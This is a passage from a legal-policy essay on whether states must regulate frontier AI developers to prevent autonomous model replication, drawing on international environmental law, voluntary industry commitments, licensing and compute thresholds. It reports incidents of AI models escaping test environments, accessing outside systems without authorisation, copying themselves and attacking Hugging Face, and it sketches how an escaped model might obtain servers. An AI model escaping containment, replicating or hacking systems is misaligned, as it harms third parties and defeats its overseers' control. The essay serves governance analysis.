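Few real cases will be as clear as the ministry without inspectors. In *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, the law professor Benoit Mayer (2026) points out that the court, in its climate opinion, called its standard stringent and said that judges should determine its content objectively, but named no concrete method for checking whether a state has complied. What a state can do depends on its economy, politics, geography and much else. Mayer warns that such general statements could give both sides of a political dispute arguments. An AI power could insist that three inspectors were its best effort while its neighbours demanded thirty, and the opinions would provide no way to decide how many were enough.

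Christina Voigt, who was lead counsel for the conservation body IUCN in the climate proceedings, takes a more confident view in *Doing the Utmost* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). She argues that due diligence is neither discretionary nor indeterminate, because the courts have supplied a detailed set of factors, from scientific information to risk assessment. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has added others, such as permanent monitoring of what a state's measures achieve. The list shows that the standard has content, but it doesn't fully resolve Mayer's objection, because the factors have no weights and a judge must still decide how much a weak score on one of them matters.

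Mayer's own solution is more useful. He thinks the ICJ hinted at a method in which judges treat particular steps as indicators of diligence. If a state repeatedly fails to take steps that any diligent government would take, the court may presume a breach, and the state must then rebut that presumption. He finds a similar approach in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), where the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had not met its obligations because of "critical lacunae" in its climate policy. Judges have been much less willing to set numerical targets. The Dutch Supreme Court held the government to a 25 per cent cut in emissions by 2020 in a 2019 ruling, but few courts have followed it.

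The six questions can work as indicators of this kind. A court would probably not tell a government how many inspectors to employ or where to set a compute threshold, but it could easily see that there were no inspectors, or that the threshold exempted every developer in the country. A presumption would also ease the problem of proof that defeated Argentina, because the government that holds the inspection records would have to explain the gap. The vagueness objection is therefore right that nobody can say exactly when a state has done enough, but it is much weaker when a state has done very little. Mayer leaves open which indicators to use and how much weight to give each. Settling this is harder for AI than for climate change, where treaties already list many of the steps states should take.

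### How far opinions on the sea and the climate apply to AI

All of these authorities concern the environment or the sea, so applying them to AI is an argument by analogy. The two ITLOS advisory opinions and the ICJ's climate opinion are influential, but they do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case. The seabed opinion also relies on treaty wording that has no equivalent for AI. The convention calls for laws, regulations and administrative measures, and a state that sponsors a company has agreed to answer for it. A government doesn't sponsor an AI developer merely because the developer has an office in its territory.

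The International Law Commission is now studying whether due diligence has common elements across different fields. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, warns that some elements of due diligence in environmental law may be too closely tied to that field to carry over without distortion. He accepts that environmental law is a tempting template because it has the most elaborate practice. He also recalls that an earlier study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, ended its work on the subject because it lacked a workable method of comparison.

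Practice on cyber operations, the nearest digital field, gives him some support. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a norm that UN government experts agreed in 2015. It says that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The norm is voluntary, and governments disagree about whether it reflects a binding rule. In 2021 the experts added that a state that knows of such an act, or has been notified of it in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and stop it. They did not require states to monitor all digital activity on their territory.

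For a country where copies only arrive from elsewhere, this cyber norm is probably the better guide, and the question about monitoring would then be little more than whether the state responded properly to warnings. For a country where a frontier developer operates, mines and mills remain the closer analogy, so the requirements for enforcement and prior assessment have a good chance of applying there too. The details of the seabed regime, such as the sponsor's formal undertaking, are less likely to apply.

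The International Law Commission may eventually give governments firmer guidance on due diligence. It took up the topic in 2025 and received a first report in 2026, according to its guide *Due diligence in international law*. The report proposes to identify elements of due diligence that apply generally, potentially including to digital technology, but the Commission has not yet adopted any conclusions.

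## Whether voluntary industry commitments can be enough

Several leading frontier developers are based in the United States, but Congress has passed no general law on the safety of their models. Instead, the White House has persuaded six companies to make voluntary commitments, public promises that are not legally enforceable. Whether these can meet a government's duty of prevention depends on how far it may rely on agreements with companies. The Seabed Disputes Chamber considered a similar question in 2011.

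### Why a contract was not enough for seabed mining

In paragraphs 223 to 226 of the ITLOS opinion, the judges held that a state has not met its duty if it sponsors a mining company and signs an agreement with it but adopts no laws. Some of their reasons apply to AI better than others.

The judges relied partly on the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which itself calls for laws, regulations and administrative measures, and partly on the sponsor's role in protecting the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Neither point has a counterpart in AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether voluntary commitments can be enough.

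The judges also held that a contract "may not serve as an effective substitute" for legislation. They didn't explain why, but one reason is that a contract binds only the company that signs it, and a new competitor can start work without signing. A voluntary commitment by an AI company is an even weaker substitute, because a state could at least sue a mining company that broke its sponsorship agreement.

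Another objection was that a contract gives outsiders no rights. Under an agreement between Nauru and its mining company, only the company could hold Nauru to its obligations. Similarly, if an escaped model damaged a country's port or hospital, that country could not invoke a developer's promise to the White House against the United States. A statute wouldn't necessarily let foreigners sue either, but it would give an American authority the power to act, and the injured country could then complain that the authority had not used it.

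The judges' last objection, a lack of transparency, applies only in part. They pointed out that a sponsorship agreement might never become public, so other states could not check whether the sponsor had done its duty. AI companies publish many of their safety policies, so outsiders can read what a company has promised, though they usually can't see whether it is keeping those promises. Governments have also kept some arrangements secret, and one is very close to the unpublished agreement that worried the judges. In August 2026 the White House agreed on an earlier voluntary framework with the major AI companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House was not publishing the rules, which displeased smaller developers.

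Paragraph 239, later in the ITLOS opinion, may be more useful for AI than these four paragraphs. There the tribunal describes it as inherent in due diligence that the state make the company's obligations enforceable. This reasoning transfers more easily because it rests on the standard of care, not on the treaty's list of instruments. The ICJ's climate opinion supports it, since the court required legislation and means of enforcement under customary law. A government that relied on voluntary commitments alone would therefore have to explain why AI should be an exception.

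### What the companies have promised

Companies made an early set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 20 organisations agreed to them, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, each company was to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, keep its models below them and potentially halt development if it could not.

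The commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so a company's framework need not treat autonomous replication as a reason to stop. They also let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or disproportionately reveal commercial secrets, an exception quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025). The exception is partly sensible, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. The commitments say companies should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate", and each company decides what is appropriate.

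The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has fewer signatories but is more specific about oversight. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An external auditor should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

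Under the passage most relevant to replication, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A model would clearly violate this passage if it hijacked a server to run a copy of itself, but it might not if it rented the server with money it had earned, because it would have used the hosting company's website much as any customer does.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. They have set no deadline for the auditors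 to finish their work.

A company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding." When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with it. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission might pursue a developer that falsely advertised its safety practices, but a developer could avoid the charge by openly withdrawing the promise.

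| Question | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule binding? | No | No |
| Does it cover all relevant operators? | Only the organisations that agreed | Six companies, without the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft |
| Is risk assessed beforehand? | Yes, before and during training "as appropriate" | Companies monitor capabilities during training and deployment |
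| Is conduct monitored? | By each company | By an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Is breach punished? | No | No |
| Is the rule kept up to date? | Each company may revise its framework and must explain why | Signatories meet regularly to set standards |

The accord's strongest feature is its outside auditor, which the Seoul text does not require. A competent auditor could notice, for example, that a company had stopped running its replication test. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord gives no public official the power to order a correction if the board disagrees. Amazon and Microsoft are absent from the accord, which matters more for replication than for most other AI risks because an escaped model is likely to look for rented computers, and both companies rent out many of them.

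### How well companies have kept their promises

Companies have done best at publishing documents. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford reported from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had issued frameworks, that Google DeepMind had updated its own, and that OpenAI had described its progress. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, also published one. This was a real achievement, since the companies faced no penalties for breaking their promise.

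Reporting on individual models has been less reliable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and limits, although it had committed to reporting such information. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* uses this case to ask how the public could verify compliance with less visible commitments. For example, few people outside Google DeepMind can tell whether the company follows its safety framework, which its own AGI Safety Council reviews.

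A company can also keep a promise that barely restricts it. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticises Meta for setting a threshold that a model crosses only if it has "all of [the] enabling capabilities" a threat requires. A model that helps with only one important step would stay below it. If a company used this wording for replication, a model that could break into servers, install copies and keep them running might still count as safe because it could not obtain its own weights. If somebody else stole the weights, the model could carry out the remaining steps itself.

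Companies have also changed what their thresholds cover. Air and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight. This may be reasonable, since replication requires several skills and a company may think it can directly measure a more dangerous one, such as the ability to do AI research. But models are now far better at replicating than they were when companies began writing these policies, which on its own would be a reason to treat replication more strictly.

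Neither change necessarily broke a promise. The Seoul text, as reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, lets a company change its approach as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for replication before connecting it to the internet. The test takes six weeks, and a rival is about to release a similar product. The developer deletes the promise, posts a paragraph explaining that the market has changed, and connects the model without testing it. The developer has met the Seoul text's conditions for changing its approach, and its government has no rule to enforce, however alarmed it may be.

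The companies' promises did not prevent the security failures of 2026 either. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. The companies deserve credit for coming forward, but a promise to disclose incidents does little to prevent them. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

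A binding rule might not have prevented any of this, since companies break laws too. But under a law, an employee who sees a dangerous shortcut can report it to an inspector, who can order the company to stop. Under a voluntary commitment, the same employee can complain to managers or to a newspaper.

### The case for voluntary measures

Supporters of voluntary measures argue first that they can be put in place faster than laws. The six companies are due to have their auditors about three months after signing the accord, while a statute can take years. Congress is at an impasse, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the proposals in an earlier House report on AI "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. A detailed law passed in early 2025 might have focused on cloud accounts and missed the household devices that Anthropic warned about in October 2026. Companies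 can rewrite a policy in an afternoon, and their own engineers usually know best how their models fail.

The US government also prefers this approach on principle. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the commitment as a path toward a standard of self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Londoño still finds that it leaves questions about frontier AI governance unanswered.

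Other dangerous industries provide better evidence than the AI companies' short record. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) found that industry consortia had been key to making aviation and nuclear power safer. In a consortium, engineers from different companies can compare failures frankly, and a company has a strong interest in its competitors' safety when one accident could turn the public against all of them. Frontier AI developers are in much the same position, which is a good reason for them to meet regularly, as the accord provides.

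But airlines and nuclear operators work under regulators that can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. An airline that ignored its competitors' advice would still have to satisfy an inspector. Because these industries' voluntary schemes add to binding rules, their success is weak evidence of how well such schemes would work alone.

The argument from speed also weakens with time. A voluntary commitment is a reasonable first response to a new danger. In February 2025, Wildeford defended the Paris frameworks as a better starting point than people might think, and added that "stronger measures will soon be necessary". Since then, models have copied themselves across borders in tests and attacked Hugging Face, but the federal response is still voluntary.

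Companies' expertise is a reason to let them help write the rules, but not to let them judge their own compliance. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is less critical of self-regulation but concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to support it.

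### Whether a government could rely on the accord in court

Suppose a signatory's model escapes in 2027, copies itself onto servers in another country and disables a hospital network there. The United States might say that it had brought the companies together, obtained specific promises and set deadlines. These efforts would put it in a better position than a government that had done nothing.

The defence would probably still fail if the government had only voluntary commitments to show. A state can choose which measures to take, but it must be able to enforce at least some of them. The injured country could point out that if a company had refused to hire an auditor, the White House could only have complained or perhaps stopped buying that company's products.

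The accord would also help to prove that the government knew of the danger, and when. A government that has asked companies to make sure their models don't hack other people's systems can hardly claim that such hacking was unforeseeable. Voluntary commitments can therefore weaken a state's legal position if it takes no further action.

American lawyers could answer that general laws already bind AI companies. Duball reports a class action in California that accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer-fraud law through the attack on Hugging Face. The threat of damages can make a company more careful, and a court should take that threat into account. But lawsuits usually follow harm, and Anthropic's investor prospectus cites uncertainty about which laws apply to harms from chatbots. A company that doesn't know whether it would be liable has less reason to spend money on prevention. Computer-fraud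 law also doesn't require anyone to test a model before connecting it to the internet.

The government could more plausibly defend the promises as a temporary measure while Congress prepared a law, though this defence would depend on its actual plans. Legislation takes time, and a court would be unlikely to condemn a government for relying on promises in the meantime. The accord also includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to codify its measures. But Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose, which makes it hard to present the promises as temporary.

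Voluntary commitments alone are therefore very unlikely to be enough for a state with frontier developers on its territory. This conclusion is less certain than the one for seabed mining, because no treaty explicitly requires AI laws and it is disputed whether the duty applies to AI. But if the duty does apply, voluntary commitments lack enforcement by a public authority, which is the part of due diligence on which the judges have agreed most clearly.

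### Laws that make companies keep their own policies

A legislature can make company promises enforceable without writing a detailed technical code. It can require each frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety policy, and let an authority fine any company that violates its own policy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes this approach. The European Union combines a voluntary code of practice with the binding duties in its AI Act.

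Such a law would keep much of what supporters like about voluntary measures. Engineers would still design the tests, and a company could change them when a better method appeared. But the authority could intervene in the example of the developer that connected its model without the six-week test. If the company skipped the test while its promise was in force, it would break the law. If it wanted to delete the promise first, the law could require 60 days' notice and a written justification, which would give officials time to object.

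The main weakness of enforcing voluntary commitments is that the company still decides what to promise. A developer that commits to a demanding replication test risks a fine if it falls behind schedule, while one that promises only to "consider" the risk is almost impossible to catch in breach. Enforcement alone would therefore reward vague policies. Companies might also remove promises they would have kept voluntarily, because their lawyers would worry about liability.

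According to the ITLOS opinion, the International Seabed Authority's environmental rules are a minimum for seabed mining, and a sponsoring state may impose stricter ones. Mining companies therefore could not write their own obligations, and the sponsoring state's task was to make the existing ones enforceable. No international body sets minimum rules for AI developers, so a national law would have to set them.

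The list of minimum requirements for replication could be fairly short. The law could require every policy to cover the model's ability to obtain computers, copy its weights and survive attempts to remove it, and to state what result would stop the company from connecting the model to the internet. It could also require the company to secure the weights and keep records that an inspector can read. An authority would need the power to reject a policy that formally met these requirements but had no practical effect, such as one with a threshold no model could ever cross.

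## Licensing the training of frontier models

Under licensing, a developer may not start training a frontier model until a public authority has approved it, whereas a law that makes companies keep their own safety policies lets them start without approval. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles call for prior approval of hazardous activities, which gives licensing a more direct legal basis than most other measures against replication. Licensing is also harder to design, because a legislature must decide in advance which models need a licence, and the usual measure, the amount of computation used in training, has become much less reliable.

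### How a licence would work

Suppose a developer plans to train a 500-billion-parameter model and then turn it into an agent through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The developer would apply for a licence before training starts. Anyone who later bought the weights or substantially retrained the model would also need one, since a careful developer could otherwise sell the model to a careless one.

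The application would state how much computation the developer plans to use, where the training will happen, who can access the weights and how staff could stop every running agent. It would also list the replication tests the developer will run and the results that would make it stop training. The authority can't test a model before it is trained, so it would judge the security of the site and a forecast of the model's abilities.

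Later approvals could be based on measurements. The developer would need one approval before giving its agents tools and a network connection, and another before release. Publishing the weights deserves a separate decision because nobody can reverse it.

Licensing should start before training because reinforcement learning often gives a model tools long before any customer sees it. Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent this or the attack on Hugging Face.

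The reviewers would need to understand these systems, so a technical body such as Britain's AI Security Institute would suit the role. A government could also use private auditors, since the Commission's commentary on its articles, published by the United Nations, allows a non-governmental body to evaluate a risk assessment. But the commentary presumes that the state will accept responsibility for that body's conclusions, so a government that relied on a careless auditor could not blame the auditor in court.

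The licence might require the developer to log what its agents do, allow unannounced inspections and repeat the replication tests at fixed intervals. Approval could lapse after two years, or sooner if the developer used a quarter more computation than planned or the model was far more capable than forecast.

Withdrawing a pulp mill's licence stops its pollution, but a developer that loses its licence still has the model's weights. The authority would therefore need the power to order the developer to delete the weights or store them securely, and to continue inspections afterwards. If the developer has already published the weights, withdrawing the licence achieves almost nothing.

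### What nuclear licensing offers

Nuclear power has the best-known licensing system of this type. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. It files a detailed analysis of possible accidents, which the regulator's staff and an independent committee review. The operating licence sets technical limits, lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed. The operator must seek an amendment before making certain changes, and the regulator stations inspectors at the plant.

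Separate approvals for building and operating would suit AI well. Resident inspectors would too, because agents can misbehave at any time. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of nuclear plants and large banks.

The safety analysis is much harder to copy. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core will behave if a pump fails, but nobody can tell from a training plan whether the model will be good at breaking into servers. A reactor also runs for decades, so a review lasting several years is tolerable, whereas a frontier model may be outdated within months. An AI authority would have to decide in weeks, relying on standard tests and its earlier inspections of the developer's site.

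Governments can also choose something weaker than a licence:

| Form of control | What the developer must do | What the authority can do beforehand | Main gap for replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Put its name and activities on an official list | Nothing | Officials know who trains models but can't stop them |
| Notification | Report a particular model or training run | Nothing, unless another law allows it | The developer may continue while officials read the report |
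| Approval before release | Pass a review before customers get the model | Refuse release | A model may escape during training or internal testing |
| Licence before training | Get approval for training and for each later stage | Refuse or stop each stage | The forecast of the model's abilities may be wrong |

### Whether international law requires prior approval

Under Article 6 of the 2001 articles, a state "shall require its prior authorization" for any activity that risks significant harm across a border, any major change in such an activity, and any change that would make a harmless activity risky. The Commission calls this requirement a fundamental principle.

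The commentary's examples of a major change include extra production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. Giving a model thousands of agents and internet access would be a comparable change. Article 6 also covers activities that began before the state adopted the rules, so a government could not exempt every model already in use, though it could give developers time to comply. If a developer breaks the terms, the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) require the state to act and, "where necessary", end the authorisation.

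The commentary on Article 6 lets states choose the form of authorisation but doesn't suggest that they may do without it. The commentary on Article 5, which deals with implementation, leaves it "entirely up to them" to decide on necessary and appropriate measures, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber likewise declined to list any. But Article 5 is about how a state carries out the other articles, including Article 6, so this discretion is a weaker objection to requiring a licence than it looks.

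A better objection is that the articles are not binding as a treaty. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of them, according to a UN introductory paper, and a UN Secretariat survey found only five cases in which they were invoked, some only implicitly. The ICJ has also been much firmer about requiring risk assessment beforehand than about requiring permission. But the European Court of Human Rights has called for rules on licensing dangerous activities, so support for licensing does not come from the Commission alone.

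The articles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. According to the commentary, the harm must result from the nature of the activity and not from a later policy decision. In its example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode, but not the risk that somebody will fire the weapons. A model that escapes and does damage itself is more like the explosion, while one that attacks a hospital on its user's orders is more like a fired weapon. Even for an escaped model, a lawyer would have to show physical effects.

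Article 8 is a reason not to copy the whole scheme into AI law. It requires a state to notify the countries likely to be affected and to wait up to six months for their response before deciding on authorisation. A smelter near a border may threaten only one neighbour, but a replicating model could reach any country with computers on the internet. Read literally, Article 8 would make the state wait for responses from nearly every government before deciding on each application. The notification must also include technical information, which might help somebody attack the developer. A general notice describing the licensing system would be more sensible.

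Because a state can choose the form of its regulation, its parliament could adopt a lighter system, with a general permit for all training that meets fixed security conditions and individual approval only for the riskiest steps, such as connecting powerful agents to the internet. A state that preferred strict inspection could argue that inspection was equivalent to licensing, provided that its inspectors could forbid a dangerous step before the developer took it. A system in which no official could forbid such a step would be much harder to defend.

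Registration is close to the minimum in either case. Under the commentary, a state must find out whether risky activities are taking place on its territory, and it can hardly do so without a list of who is training frontier models. Licensing also produces records of applications, test results and refusals. These give a careful government good evidence of its diligence, which it needs since the Commission puts the greater burden of proof on the state where the activity takes place.

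### Measuring a model by its computation

A law must say which developers need to apply. Most recent laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. Developers can estimate it before they start with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

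The planned model with 500 billion parameters might train on 20 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model that copied itself in tests, would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations if it trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Law | Threshold | What counts towards it | Model with 500 billion parameters | Model with 27 billion parameters |
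|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | All training before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data | Six times over | About a quarter of the threshold |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ | The original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes | 60% of the threshold | About 2% of the threshold |
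| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with further criteria on technology and risk | All training of the system | 60% of the threshold | About 2% of the threshold |

None of these thresholds requires a developer to get a licence. In Europe, a developer that exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, while in California and South Korea it must manage or disclose risks.

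Whether a model crosses a legal threshold can depend on which stages of training the law counts. The formula covers only the initial training on text. If the developer of the larger model used another 5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, which would exceed California's threshold because the statute counts reinforcement learning.

A model's design matters even more. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only the active ones. If a model stored 500 billion parameters but used 40 billion at a time, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below all three thresholds. Its weights would still take up as much disk space as if it used all 500 billion for each token.

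### Capable models below the threshold

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations now looks too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the disclosure as adding that many took considerably fewer, and notes that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post pointed out that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may still have crossed the threshold.

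According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone may miss capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A company that asks for a rule likely to burden itself is worth listening to, though a large company can also bear that burden more easily than a small one.

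Even a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not cover the 27-billion-parameter model. Lowering it to 10²⁴ would, but the authority would have many more applicants, most of them harmless. A thousand processors that each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could train that model in about ten weeks, and many companies can afford to do so.

Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Because the Seabed Disputes Chamber requires rules to be kept under review, a legislature should let the authority change the threshold without a new statute.

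Capability triggers avoid this because they depend on what a model can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes official hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own safeguards, modeled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. For replication, a level might depend on whether a model can install a working copy of itself on a defended server. That ability is much more closely tied to the danger than a count of operations is, but a developer can measure it only after at least part of the training is finished.

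Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan notes that it can be used to forecast the model's strength at that point. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that can teach a model to carry out long tasks, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to replicate.

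Company size is the easiest trigger to check because revenue appears in ordinary accounts. California applies its heavier duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with no income can raise money to train a frontier model, or download published weights and improve them.

These triggers work better together. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, so a compute threshold could determine who has to apply, and test results could then determine how strict the conditions are. The authority should also be able to bring a smaller model under the rules based on evidence of what it can do, as the European Commission already can under the AI Act. A developer's size is more useful for setting fees and deadlines than for granting exemptions.

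### Where governments already control release

No leading AI power appears to require approval before training. China comes close to requiring approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies wait for the regulators to accept the filing. The review focuses on content and training data, and the rules exempt research and internal use. A Chinese developer could therefore run thousands of agents inside its own network without this approval.

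The United States has adopted something similar without a licensing law. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). It has a capability trigger, since officials are to use classified tests of cyber skills to decide which models it covers. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

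Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable. The department acted after reports that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department let about 100 trusted organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The models were offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

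OpenAI then released its GPT-5.6 models only to partners whose names it had given to the government. The CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use new models, although a White House official denied that the White House approves releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only".

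The June episode shows that a government can get a frontier model switched off quickly. As a licensing system, though, the American arrangement has serious gaps. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is unclear even which models the unpublished framework covers. Heath (2026) criticises the executive order in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Both are hard to reconcile with the Seabed Disputes Chamber's requirement that measures not be arbitrary.

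The controls also have the wrong scope for preventing replication. They apply to release and foreign access, so a model could still escape during training. The review excludes models with published weights, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), even though these are the models that have copied themselves in tests.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in September, would require National Security Agency review of models before their release. Mills reports that the agency would check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would not cover autonomous replication unless its sponsors add it.

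### Supporters and critics

Licensing once had industry support. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to do so. Neither proposal became law. By June 2026 OpenAI was accepting temporary limits on its models but opposing a permanent approval requirement, according to 虎嗅网's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026).

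The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain development as well as deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This matters for licensing because a regulator cannot reliably enforce a condition that nobody can check.

Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, doubts that governments can define what they want to control or hire enough people who understand it. He asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover an ordinary coding agent that improves a training program. Replication is easier to define, since a test can show whether a model installs a working copy of itself. The shortage of staff is a more serious problem. Lorica considers private testers but notes that credit rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. An authority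 could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the tester itself and charging the developer. Lorica also supports concrete security requirements for training, which would make up much of a licence.

Delay costs developers money because they earn much of their return soon after release. 虎嗅网 warns that ad hoc approvals could disrupt investment, and that strict limits might leave the strongest models with a few approved organisations and weaken everyone else's cyber defences. It also reports an alternative proposed by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that the government certify private auditors and protect companies that pass their audits from some liability. His plan would cause less delay, but it would count as prior authorisation only if the law barred developers that failed the audit from continuing.

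Licensing could also entrench the largest companies. An application that costs $5 million would add 0.5% to the budget of a developer spending $1 billion on a model, but 25% to the budget of one spending $20 million. Fees that rise with the size of the project would help, as would free access to the official tests.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could slow the country's companies and help Chinese competitors. A government may weigh that risk when it chooses between reasonable measures, but it cannot expect a neighbour whose hospitals have been damaged to accept competition as a reason for having had no controls. The competition argument is strongest against long reviews of ordinary releases and much weaker against a requirement to secure a training network before using it.

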